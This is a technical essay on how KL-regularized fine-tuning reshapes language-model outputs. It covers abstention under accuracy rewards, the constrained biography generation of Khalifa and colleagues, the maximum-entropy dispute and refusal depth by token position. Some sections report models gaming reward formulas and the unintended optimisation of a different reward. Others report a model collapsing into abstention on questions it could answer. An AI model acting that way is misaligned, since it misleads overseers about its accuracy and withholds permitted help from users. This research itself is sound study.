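The parties agree on the mathematics. Minimising KL(q‖a) subject only to new proportions within a condition lowers the probability of that condition. Preventing this requires assuming that the condition's probability does not change, or using a model or a divergence that has the same effect. Eva and colleagues prove that the explicit assumption is sufficient. Once Judy adds the requirement that Red remain at one half, every f-divergence gives 1/2 for Blue, 3/8 for Red Headquarters and 1/8 for Red Second Company.

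In language-model training, the dataset fixes the prompts, so the effect can make a kind of response rarer, such as verse in the storm example, but not a kind of prompt. Developers can prevent this by also fixing how often that kind of response should occur.

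## Penalising false statements and the number of statements a model makes

Developers often want a model to be right when it states a fact, but have no view on how often it should state one. This rule sets the proportion of true statements among responses that state a fact, but not how common those responses should be. The officer's message to Judy Benjamin had the same form, so a minimum-KL update should make the model state fewer facts.

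### The cost of accuracy in statements

Suppose a base model is asked when a minor composer was born. It gives a date in 80% of its responses, and 60% of those dates are right. In the other 20%, it says that it doesn't know or talks about the music. The developers require 90% of the dates to be right. The change within the date-giving responses is D = 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) = 0.226 nats. By the exp(−D) law, the odds of giving a date fall from 4 to 4 × 0.797 = 3.19, so the closest policy gives a date in 76.1% of responses. If every date must be right, exp(−D) is 0.6 and the share falls to 70.6%.

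The fall is much larger when the base model is usually wrong. If only 1% of its dates are right, D is 3.82 and the 90% rule cuts the share of responses with a date from 80% to about 8%.

A second constraint, that 80% of responses give a date, prevents the fall. Adding it raises the divergence only from 0.177 to 0.181 nats for the base model that is right 60% of the time. For the model that is right 1% of the time, the divergence doubles from 1.53 to 3.06 nats. The effect should therefore be easiest to see on questions that the base model nearly always gets wrong.

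The table compares these updates with two rewards, for the base model that is right 60% of the time:

| | Right date | Wrong date | No date | Gives a date | Accuracy of dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.0% | 32.0% | 20.0% | 80.0% | 60% |
| Dates right 90% of the time | 68.5% | 7.6% | 23.9% | 76.1% | 90% |
| Same, with the share of dates fixed | 72.0% | 8.0% | 20.0% | 80.0% | 90% |
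| Dates always right | 70.6% | 0% | 29.4% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Penalty on wrong dates | 65.5% | 7.3% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 90% |
| Reward for right dates only | 68.5% | 19.4% | 12.1% | 87.9% | 78% |

### How the reward treats silence

A penalty on wrong dates lowers their probability and keeps the ratio of right dates to silence at 48 to 20. With a penalty of 1 and β = 0.56, 90% of the tilted model's dates are right, but it gives a date in only 72.7% of responses, fewer than under the 90% rule. As β approaches zero, that share falls to 70.6% and the model approaches the filtered model for the test "contains no wrong date".

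Rewarding only right dates instead makes the model give dates more often. Wrong dates and silence both go unrewarded, so they become rarer by the same factor. In the last row of the table, the model gives as many right dates as under the 90% rule, but it gives a date in 87.9% of responses.

The 90% rule also corresponds to a reward of 1 for a right date, −9 for a wrong one and 0 for silence. With this reward, a rational agent answers only when its chance of being right exceeds 90%. Kalai and colleagues recommended scores of this kind in 2025, arguing that ordinary right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each fixed penalty gives only one trade-off between accuracy and the share of questions answered.

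Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, derive an expression that contains the exp(−D) law, though they use it for another purpose. They separate the decision to answer from the content of the answer. Setting their gradient to zero gives

log-odds of answering = base log-odds + (expected score of an answer)/β − (K_ans − K_abs)

where K_ans is the divergence of the policy's answers from the base model's answers, and K_abs is the same for abstentions, meaning responses that decline to answer. At 90% accuracy, the 1/−9/0 score has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. If abstentions keep their old wording, K_abs is also zero, and the log-odds fall by K_ans, which is D. As Che and colleagues put it, "abstaining hides content drift from the KL".

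The expression also shows how easily the reward can outweigh the law. The 1/−9/0 score produces exactly 90% accuracy when β is about 5.6. At β = 1, practically every date is right, the expected score is close to 1, and the model gives a date in 86.7% of responses, so more accuracy comes with more statements.

### Conditions in the prompt

The law applies only to conditions that the model can avoid meeting. Suppose 80% of the prompts in a dataset ask for a date, and the model always gives one. The rule "when a user asks for a date, be right 90% of the time" then has the same numbers as before. An update that could change the prompts would reduce the share of date questions to 76.1%, but in training the dataset fixes that share at 80%.

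A factual question usually combines the two kinds of condition. The user decides whether to ask, and the model's response determines whether the condition "gives a date" holds. The rule "When asked, give the right date" counts silence as a failure, so the update makes silence rarer, whereas the model can satisfy "When you give a date, be right" by staying silent.

Fixed prompts also change the size of the effect. Suppose the base model is right 95% of the time on half of the prompts and 25% on the other half, and gives a date in 80% of responses to each. Its overall accuracy is still 60%. The closest policy with 90% accuracy over the whole dataset gives a date in 82.8% of responses to the easy prompts and 62.0% to the hard ones, or 72.4% overall. A forecast based only on average accuracy would give 76.1%, so a benchmark's overall scores are not enough to check the law.

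### Training that rewards only right answers

Nobody appears to have tested the exp(−D) law on a language model. A direct test would estimate accuracy and abstention for each training prompt from samples of the base model, train with a known reward and a fairly large β, and sample the tuned model on the same prompts. Existing experiments were designed to reduce hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, and most report only benchmark totals. Their results can still be compared with the direction of change that the tilt predicts.

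In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 mathematics problems with a KL weight of 0.001. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", which the prompts told the model to reply if it didn't know. On word problems with no answer, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. The training data for these runs contained no unanswerable problems, so the change must have come through the network's shared parameters.

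The same sharing can also increase refusals. When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the same model for refusing them, it refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. It also refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, which were absent from training, compared with 9% after ordinary training. Its accuracy on a set of grade-school problems was 85%, five percentage points lower than after ordinary training.

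Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, provide a sharper check because they report wrong answers as well as right ones. They trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with a KL weight of 0.001. The algorithm was GRPO, which samples several responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. One version of the reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, without access to retrieved documents, were as follows:

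| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Reward for right answers only | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Abstention scored between right and wrong | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

The tilt correctly predicts that rewarding only right answers will reduce abstention. But it also lowers the probability of a wrong answer on every prompt, whereas wrong answers rose by 12.7 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed the same pattern, with wrong answers rising from 48.1% to 64.5%. The comparison is imperfect because the formula concerns sampled responses to training prompts, while Wei and colleagues tested on other questions and always took the most probable next token. Even so, someone using the formula to forecast these results would have expected wrong answers to fall.

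The likely cause is again the shared parameters. Training rewards some attempts to answer but no abstentions, so it strengthens a general tendency to attempt an answer, even on questions the model will get wrong. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes a similar argument about rewards for outcomes. It cites a benchmark of 20 datasets on which fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention performance by 24% on average.

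When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could use retrieved documents, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 39.5%, and abstentions from 7.7% to 0.2%. Both falls are in the direction expected from the tilt. With retrieval, the model could learn to answer more questions correctly, so fewer of its former abstentions became errors.

### Training that allows "I don't know"

In the last row of the table above, Wei and colleagues gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The share of questions that the model attempted fell from 84.6% to 55.0%, while its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 47% to 70%. The law also predicts a fall in the share attempted, but only to 83.1% when all the questions are treated as one pool. Differences between easy and hard questions could account for some of the gap. The reward also favours abstention directly wherever the model is more likely to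 be wrong than right, so the result provides little evidence about the exp(−D) term.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, this time with retrieval. The model abstained on 15.4% of questions when the reward was −0.5, 24.0% when it was 0 and 33.7% when it was +0.5. Abstention rose with the reward, as the tilt predicts, but by far too little. With β at 0.001, adding 0.5 to the reward for one kind of response multiplies its odds by exp(500). If training had reached the optimum, the model would have switched abruptly from one behaviour to another as the reward increased. These models had therefore stopped well short of the optimum, and their abstention rates depend on how training proceeded as well as on the objective.

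A small change in the reward can affect some models much more than others. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), the two-billion-parameter Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct went from almost never abstaining on medical multiple-choice questions to always abstaining as the abstention reward rose from −0.5 to 0.3. At 0.3, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 41.0% of them. The tilt can multiply a tiny probability by a very large factor, but training can reinforce only the responses it samples. On open-ended questions, the base models rarely said "I don't know", so the algorithm had too few examples to reinforce, and the same training failed to reduce hallucination.

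The closest real counterpart to the penalty on wrong dates is the reward that Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. The reward is 0 if a second model finds that retrieved documents contradict any part of the response, and 1 otherwise, so "I don't know" earns 1. They trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and a KL weight of 0.001. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and the trained model abstained on 55.2% of questions. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, which implies that the model attempted about 92% of questions before training and 45% after.

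The tilt for this reward moves probability from wrong answers to right answers and abstentions, keeping the ratio between those two the same. Right answers should therefore have become more common on every prompt, but they fell from about 20% to 18% of the total. Lost knowledge does not explain the fall, because when Chen, Asai and colleagues told the model that it had to answer, its accuracy was 20.6%, slightly above the base model's 20.2%. Some abstentions had replaced right answers that the model could still give.

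Che and colleagues produced a far more extreme case by training Qwen2.5-1.5B with a penalty for errors on a mixture of questions for which answering everything loses points on average. On 500 other questions, which the model answered correctly 94–97% of the time when forced to answer, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL penalty, and the median stayed at 1.000.

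Che and colleagues prove that this collapse would not occur if each prompt had its own parameter for whether to answer, because the hard questions could not then affect the easy ones. The KL penalty fails to prevent the collapse because its pull back towards answering weakens as the probability of answering approaches zero. In a single run with a seven-billion-parameter model, the collapse lasted roughly 6,000 steps before the model recovered. Che and colleagues also show that when answers are rare, GRPO's rescaling of rewards makes any penalty for errors act like a penalty of 1, so the algorithm may optimise a different reward from the one developers specified.

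Several methods try to control the rate of abstention separately:

- *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), on models that use a search engine, lowers the reward for refusing when the model refuses too often in a batch and raises it when it refuses too seldom. This resembles the second constraint on how often the model gives a date.
- *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) leaves abstention out of the KL term and controls its rate through a fixed reward. The penalty then no longer holds the abstention rate near the base model's.
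- Che and colleagues require the model to answer every question during training and to report its confidence, and apply a threshold only in use. In their smaller model, this raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%.

### Longer answers and the number of claims

Rejecting every biography that contains a false statement favours short biographies, even if the developers have no preference for brevity. Suppose half of a base model's biographies make one statement and half make ten, and each statement has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. A one-statement biography then has a 90% chance of containing no errors, and a ten-statement biography has a 35% chance. If the developers keep only the error-free biographies, the share of long ones falls from 50% to 28%.

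Chen, Asai and colleagues observed a fall of this kind. After training with their all-or-nothing reward, the average number of claims in a biography dropped from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the drop was in false claims. In a separate comparison, a KL weight of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, but a weight of 0.003 did not. Both weights are so small that the tilt would remove nearly every false response, so the difference probably reflects how far training moved the model and by what route.

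Rewards based on precision, the fraction of claims that are right, also tend to favour short responses, which can reach 100% more easily. In an influential early method, Tian and colleagues (2023) trained models to prefer the more factual of two of their own responses. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a similar method as a baseline, but accepted only pairs of nearly equal length so that the model would not learn to prefer short answers. Before that, they had trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the most precise of ten responses to each prompt, which raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but reduced the number of supported claims per response from 23.5 to 17.5.

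Reinforcement learning then reversed the fall. With a reward for precision alone and a KL term, precision reached 69.7% and supported claims rose to 30.0. The way the reward was calculated could explain this result, which otherwise looks like evidence against the law. To avoid dividing by zero, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues defined precision as the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims plus one. A response whose only claim is supported therefore scores 0.5, and a response with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.91. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, note that this formula rewards additional claims even when the proportion of supported claims stays the same.

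Amatya and colleagues repeated the method with a tenth of the original training and a restricted set of trainable parameters. In biographies, precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% and supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. On general factual prompts, precision rose from 61.9% to 64.7% and supported claims fell from 20.0 to 18.1. The law predicts more accuracy with fewer statements, but the reward hardly rose during this run, so the changes may have little to do with the objective.

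Some methods make answers shorter by design. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explicitly penalises length, and *Factuality on Demand* (2026) creates its training examples by deleting the claims the model is least confident in. Another method that Amatya and colleagues reproduced used very short answers as supervised examples, and the model gave one-word replies to prompts that called for an essay. In each case, the training method would explain a fall in the number of statements without the exp(−D) law.

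Counting claims can also miss a change in their relevance. Amatya and colleagues found that 36% of the biographies from their version of the precision-trained model contained claims that were supported but irrelevant to the prompt. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had seen the same problem in an early experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

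## Requiring an average: the biography experiments and the dispute over maximum entropy

The developers in the previous section set rewards without stating in advance what share of responses should be accurate. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) specified the shares they wanted and computed the I-projection explicitly before training a network to match it. They used the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, and fine-tuned it on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it then generated were about women. A strong enough reward for biographies of women would have eliminated biographies of men, so they instead required that, on average, half of the biographies be about women.

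### Fitting the multipliers and training the policy

The feature is 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 for any other, and its average must be 0.5. The closest distribution to the base model that meets this condition is an exponential tilt, but nobody can list every possible biography to find the multiplier λ. Khalifa and colleagues therefore drew 20,000 biographies from the base model and gave each a weight of exp(λ × feature). The weighted share of biographies about women estimates their share under the tilt, a technique called importance sampling. An optimiser adjusted λ until this estimate was close to the target. With several features, it adjusted several multipliers at once.

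For a single yes-or-no feature, there is also a formula. The tilt multiplies the odds of a "yes" by exp(λ), so moving from a base rate A to a target μ requires

λ = logit μ − logit A, where logit x = log[x/(1 − x)]

Going from 7.4% to 50% takes a λ of 2.53, which multiplies the odds by 12.5.

The tilt gives any finished biography a score, a(y) exp(λf(y)), but a language model writes one token at a time and can't read the next token off that score. Khalifa and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the tilted distribution. Their algorithm samples biographies from a proposal model, weights each by its score divided by its probability under the proposal, and adjusts the policy to make the heavily weighted biographies more probable. The base model is the first proposal, and the policy replaces it once the policy is closer to the tilted distribution.

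This procedure minimizes KL(p‖policy), where p is the tilt. KL-regularized reinforcement learning minimizes KL(policy‖p) instead. The two objectives have the same optimum if the network can represent p, but may lead to different policies if it cannot.

### How far the biographies moved

A rule based on pronouns decided whether a biography was about a woman, and lists of words such as "actress" and "footballer" identified professions. The table shows two runs, one with a single requirement and one with four:

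| Run | Feature | Required | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Professions | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Professions | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Professions | Business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Professions | Sport | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |

Khalifa and colleagues give slightly different figures elsewhere in the paper, including 35.6% for women. Every share moved in the required direction, but those that had to rise a long way ended well below their targets.

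Four more runs required every biography to be about a single profession and half of them to be about women:

| Profession | Share before | Share after | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 17.5% | 92.9% | 7.4% | 31.9% |
| Art | 11.4% | 88.6% | 7.4% | 36.6% |
| Business and politics | 10.1% | 82.4% | 7.4% | 37.7% |
| Science | 1.2% | 74.7% | 7.4% | 28.8% |

Part of the shortfall may come from the fitting. The optimiser stopped once the squared error fell below 0.01, so an estimate of 40% women counted as meeting a target of 50%. If the estimate rose from 7.4% and the optimiser stopped at about 40%, the network's 36.7% was close to the target it was actually given. The loose threshold cannot explain the shortfall in science biographies. Any multipliers that passed the test in the four-profession run would have given at least 30% science biographies, apart from sampling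 error, but the trained model wrote about 20%.

The rest of the gap arose in training, and another experiment in the paper suggests how. Khalifa and colleagues generated a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", and fine-tuned the model on most of them. These texts were exact samples from the filtered model, with no multipliers to fit. At the point in training when the tuned model best predicted held-out texts, only 56% of its own output contained the word. Further training raised that share, but the model began to memorise its examples. The shortfall could be due to the network's limits or to the small number of examples.

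Khalifa and colleagues reported only the features they had constrained. They gave no figures for professions in the run on women, or for women in the four-profession run, so their results do not show whether any untargeted features shifted. The tilt implies specific shifts. Suppose art accounted for 20% of the base model's biographies of women and 9% of its biographies of men. Raising the share of women from 7.4% to 50% would then raise art from 9.8% to 14.5% of all biographies. Women would go from 15% of the artists to 69%, but would remain a minority in any profession where they had made up less than 7.4%. Khalifa and colleagues could have computed the actual prediction for every profession from the 20,000 weighted samples, then tested it by counting professions in the trained model's output.

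### Jaynes's die

Khalifa and colleagues present their method as a generalisation of Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy. *The status of the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2009) notes that many scientists, engineers and philosophers accepted that principle enthusiastically. Critics of the principle objected to treating a required average as if it were evidence.

Jaynes illustrated the principle with a die. Someone reports only that the average over many throws was 4.5, where a fair die would give about 3.5. What probability should each face have on the next throw? If the faces start with equal probabilities and the average must be 4.5, the minimum-KL update makes each face 1.449 times as probable as the face with one spot fewer. A six then has a probability of 34.7% and a one has 5.4%.

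In 1971, Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony asked what such a person should have believed before hearing the average. Their example was a physical system with known energy levels, but the argument also works for the die. Suppose the person thinks several averages are possible and plans to adopt the maximum entropy distribution for whichever one they learn. By the law of total probability, their present probability for each face must equal the mean of the probabilities they might adopt, weighted by how likely they think each possible average is.

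Write x for exp(λ), so that face i has a probability proportional to xⁱ. Then compare the faces 1 and 6 with the faces 3 and 4:

(x + x⁶) − (x³ + x⁴) = x(1 − x²)(1 − x³)

The right-hand side is positive for every positive x except 1. The person will therefore consider a one or a six more probable than a three or a four after learning any average other than 3.5. At an average of 4.5, the probabilities are 40.2% and 28.0%. But now, before learning the average, they consider the two pairs equally probable. Their present and future probabilities are consistent only if they are already certain that the average will be 3.5, which is absurd for a die that nobody has examined.

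Tribus and Motroni, in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, replied that the result shows no inconsistency and demonstrates that maximum entropy agrees with Bayes' equation. They pointed to the expected value given the background information alone. For example, someone who gives every face of a die a probability of 1/6 can calculate that the expected value is 3.5 and be certain of it. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, maintained that the original criticism stood and described the difficulty as "verging on inconsistency". Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, rejected a separate defence by Hobson and extended the critique, but acknowledged that the problem arises in "a rather special situation".

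Tribus and Motroni have a good answer if "the average" means the person's own expected value. Their answer does not help with the average of actual throws, a fact about the world that the person can be uncertain about.

*Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (Foley and Scharfenaker, 2024) separates these two meanings. It treats information about expected values as a constraint on the prior, while direct observations enter through the likelihood. A constraint on the prior is not an event that the person was waiting to observe, so there is no set of possible future constraints to average over. The expected value must still come from somewhere, and in practice it usually comes from data.

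### What else the message might have been

In 1986, Teddy Seidenfeld strengthened Friedman and Shimony's result. As Grünwald and Halpern explain in *Updating Probabilities*, he showed that when a message states a conditional probability, as Judy Benjamin's did, then under very weak conditions minimum-KL updating on that probability cannot agree with ordinary conditioning on having received the message.

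Grünwald and Halpern use the same standard of correctness. They compare updating in a "naive" space, which contains only the possible states of the world, with conditionalization in a larger space that also includes the message a person would receive in each state. *Robust Probability Updating* (Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple case in which the two differ. Someone throws a fair die in secret and reports either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}, tossing a coin to choose if both are true. After the report {1, 2, 3, 4}, naive conditionalization assigns a probability of 1/4 to a three. But the speaker makes that report every time the result is one or two, and only half the time when it is three or four, so the correct probability is 1/6.

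Naive conditionalization is right when every state compatible with a message was equally likely to produce it, a condition statisticians call coarsening at random. The condition always holds when the possible messages do not overlap, as with a test that each response either passes or fails. When messages overlap, it often fails and is sometimes impossible to satisfy. Van Ommen and colleagues propose a rule for such cases that guards against the worst way the speaker might choose a message. With a logarithmic score, the rule assigns probability 1/3 to each of one and two, and 1/6 to each of three and four, the same answer as if the speaker had chosen by tossing a coin.

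Grünwald and Halpern prove a stronger negative result for minimum-KL updating. Their result concerns two overlapping events that do not cover all the possibilities, and two possible messages, each of which gives a new probability for both events. If Jeffrey's rule cannot handle one or both messages, minimum-KL updating must disagree with conditionalization in the larger space for at least one of the messages. Jeffrey's rule is enough only if updating on one of the two probabilities happens to produce the other as well, and such coincidences make up a set of measure zero.

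To see why, suppose someone thinks rain and wind are independent and gives each a probability of 50%, so the probability of both is 25%. They expect a forecast that is equally likely to put each at 90% or each at 10%. The minimum-KL update keeps the two independent in either case, so the probability of both becomes 81% or 1%, which averages to 41% rather than the original 25%. If the person trusts the forecaster, they should have realised beforehand that rain and wind tend to occur together.

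### Sample averages and expected values

In the die example, the report gives the average of some throws, but the constraint is on an expected value. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, calls the step from data to constraint a constraint rule, and notes that setting the expected value equal to the observed average is only one such rule. He finds Jaynes's argument for this usual rule unsatisfactory, and concludes that whether maximum entropy conflicts with conditionalization depends crucially on the choice of rule.

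With little data, the usual rule gives strange answers. A four and a five also average 4.5, but few people would conclude from two such throws that a six has a probability of 35%. With more data, the rule can agree with conditionalization. Suppose a person knows that a die is fair, learns that the average of n throws was exactly 4.5, and picks one of those throws at random. Counting the equally likely sequences gives these probabilities:

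| Face | 2 throws | 4 throws | 10 throws | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3.8% | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 0% | 7.5% | 7.7% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 25% | 12.5% | 11.9% | 11.4% |
| 4 | 25% | 18.8% | 17.6% | 16.5% |
| 5 | 25% | 26.3% | 24.7% | 24.0% |
| 6 | 25% | 31.3% | 33.4% | 34.7% |

Grünwald and Halpern accept that minimum-KL updating is nearly correct for averages over large samples, and note that many successful applications use such averages. This is consistent with Friedman and Shimony's theorem. In 100 throws of a fair die, the chance that the average is 4.5 or more is below one in 50 million. Someone who knows the die is fair is therefore almost certain beforehand that the average will be close to 3.5, as the theorem requires.

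The table does not give the probabilities for the next throw, which Jaynes asked about. If the die is known to be fair, each face still has a probability of 1/6 on that throw, whatever the previous average was. Someone who assigns different probabilities must think the die might be loaded. Their probabilities then depend on which kinds of loading they consider likely, and the reported average does not settle that.

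### A fixed multiplier and a fixed target

Whether this dispute applies to tuning depends on what the developers fix in advance. If they fix β, the update is Bayesian in form, with exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood, as Korbak describes. When the reward has a maximum, developers can turn this likelihood into the probability of an actual event by generating responses from the base model and keeping each one with probability exp[(r(y) − maximum reward)/β]. The responses they keep follow the tilted distribution exactly.

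In the storm example, where the tilt multiplies the odds of verse by 4, they would keep all the verse and a quarter of the prose. That is 40% of all responses, half of them verse. The discarded 60% would all be prose. Recombining the two groups gives 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 0% = 20% verse, the base model's share. The law of total probability holds, so Friedman and Shimony's argument does not show a conflict here.

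If the developers fix a target instead, the multiplier depends on the base model, as in Dymetman's example of a 90% pass rate. The last column below shows where each of the three base models would end up with λ fixed at 2.2:

| Base pass rate | λ for a 90% target | Factor on the odds | Pass rate with λ = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 | 81 | 50% |
| 50% | 2.2 | 9 | 90% |
| 90% | 0 | 1 | 98.8% |

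A likelihood describes how strongly evidence favours one possibility over another, and it should not change with the recipient's beliefs. Here it has to favour passing responses by a factor of 81 for one model and be neutral for another. Each tuned policy is still a tilt, and one could describe it afterwards as a Bayesian update, but no single piece of evidence produces all three policies.

The choice also affects untargeted shifts, which for a yes-or-no reward are proportional to the change in the pass rate. A 90% target raises the pass rate by 80, 40 and 0 percentage points for the three models, while a fixed λ of 2.2 raises it by 40, 40 and 8.8 points. If passing and failing responses differ by the same amount in all three models, a fixed target produces the largest untargeted shift in the weakest model and none in the strongest. Repeating the update with a fixed target does not change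 a model that already meets it, but repeating it with the same β, starting from the tuned model, multiplies the odds of passing by 9 again.

Constrained RLHF, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusts a multiplier during training. Developers choose a reward, for instance for helpfulness, and set a limit on the average of a cost, for instance a harmfulness score. The algorithm raises the multiplier η on the cost when the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it, if necessary to zero, when the policy is within it. With a KL penalty, the best policy is

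p(y) = a(y) exp[(r(y) − ηc(y))/β] / Z

where c(y) is the cost. The reward has a strength that the developers fixed beforehand, while the strength of the cost term depends on the base model. If the reward alone leads to a policy within the limit, η is zero and the cost has no effect. A forecast of untargeted shifts therefore needs the final value of η, which developers can estimate from weighted samples of the base model, as Khalifa and colleagues estimated λ.

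### Instructions and reports

Developers who require half of all biographies to be about women are giving an instruction, not reporting a discovery about women or biographies. The base model's 7.4% was not a prediction of the target they would choose, and it does not have to equal the average of all the targets they might have chosen. Friedman and Shimony's argument therefore does not apply. Neither does Grünwald and Halpern's theorem, because there is no message whose origin the update should account for.

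The objection applies again when the target is an estimate. Khalifa and colleagues cite a finding that 18.58% of biographies in English Wikipedia are about women. A developer who wanted the model to match Wikipedia might require the same share of the model's biographies to be about women. The figure could be out of date or come from too small a sample, so Uffink's question about how data should determine a constraint would matter. The update would also keep the base model's mix of professions among women, which might not match Wikipedia's. The same concerns apply to constrained RLHF if developers set the limit on harmfulness by measuring a sample of human conversations.

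A pure instruction can be incomplete, although it cannot be false. "Half of the biographies should be about women" might mean half overall or half within each profession. With the invented figures from earlier, the overall requirement makes women 69% of the artists. Suppose the developers instead require women to be half of the artists and half of everyone else. Women were rarer outside art, so the update has to change the proportions more there, and by the exp(−D) law it moves probability from that group to the artists. Artists rise from 9.8% to 13.6% of all biographies, although neither requirement concerns how common artists should be. To prevent this, the developers would also have to fix the share of artists.

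## Refusal training and the first words of a response

The requirements that half of all biographies be about women and that a model refuse a dangerous request both apply to finished texts. But a language model writes one token at a time, so the minimum-KL update also determines where in a response the probabilities change. For refusals, nearly all of the change can fall on the first word.

### The update one token at a time

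Let h be the text of a response so far. Log probabilities add up over tokens, so the divergence splits by position:

KL(q‖a) = Σ over positions of E_q[KL(q(·|h)‖a(·|h))]

This is the chain rule for KL divergence. Each average is over openings sampled from the tuned policy q, so even a large change adds little to the total if it comes after an opening that q rarely produces.

Bayes' theorem gives the filtered model's probability for the next token w:

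q(w|h) = a(w|h) × a(pass|h, w) / a(pass|h)

The ratio is the base model's chance of ending acceptably after the token divided by its chance before. A token that leaves this chance unchanged keeps its old probability. For a finite β, the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's completions replaces each of these chances. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also rewrites the KL-constrained objective as a series of single-token choices. *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models* (2026) uses an approximate reweighting of this kind to steer a model that generates molecules.

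Suppose a base model refuses a certain kind of request 10% of the time, its first word settles whether it will refuse, and the developers want it to refuse 99% of the time:

| | Base model | Tilted policy | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word begins a refusal | 10% | 99% | 9.9 |
| First word begins an answer | 90% | 1% | 1/90 |
| Any later word, given the text so far | unchanged | unchanged | 1 |

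Dymetman's formula for the KL divergence needed to raise a pass rate gives 0.99 log(0.99/0.10) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.90) = 2.22 nats. All of this divergence comes from the change in the first word's probabilities. If every compliant continuation earns the same reward, the 1% of responses that still begin an answer continue exactly as they would under the base model, in accordance with Jeffrey's rule.

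The result changes if the first word almost completely determines whether the response is a refusal. Suppose the base model still refuses 10% of the time overall, but one in a thousand of its responses that begin as answers turns into a refusal. The tilt multiplies the odds of refusing by 891 after every opening, so the chance of a refusal after a compliant opening rises from 0.1% to 47%. The divergence at the later words is 2.57 nats after such an opening, but only 1.9% of the tilted policy's responses begin that way, so the later words contribute only 0.05 of the total 2.22 nats.

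An ideal update could therefore make a model much more likely to stop partway through a harmful answer and refuse, with little effect on the total KL divergence. Training could easily fail to teach this behavior. At the start, the model often begins to comply but rarely recovers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it seldom samples a compliant opening to recover from.

### Measurements by position

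In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the pretrained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-tuned versions. They paired each of 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer and calculated KL(tuned‖base) for the next token at each position in the answer. In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

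They also showed that a refusal's opening strongly affects whether the rest of the response is harmful. The pretrained Llama model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its response had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. If the requests are treated as one pool, filtering out the Llama model's harmful responses would require a KL divergence of 1.16 nats at the start of a response, but only 0.02 nats after that opening. The pretrained models already tended to continue a refusal once it had begun, so an update that made them refuse had little to change after the opening.

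The tuned models' choice of words is harder to explain. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's tuned version began 96.7% with "I am unable". The filtered model would keep the base model's relative odds among all acceptable openings, so the theory predicts such uniformity only if the base model's refusals were equally uniform.

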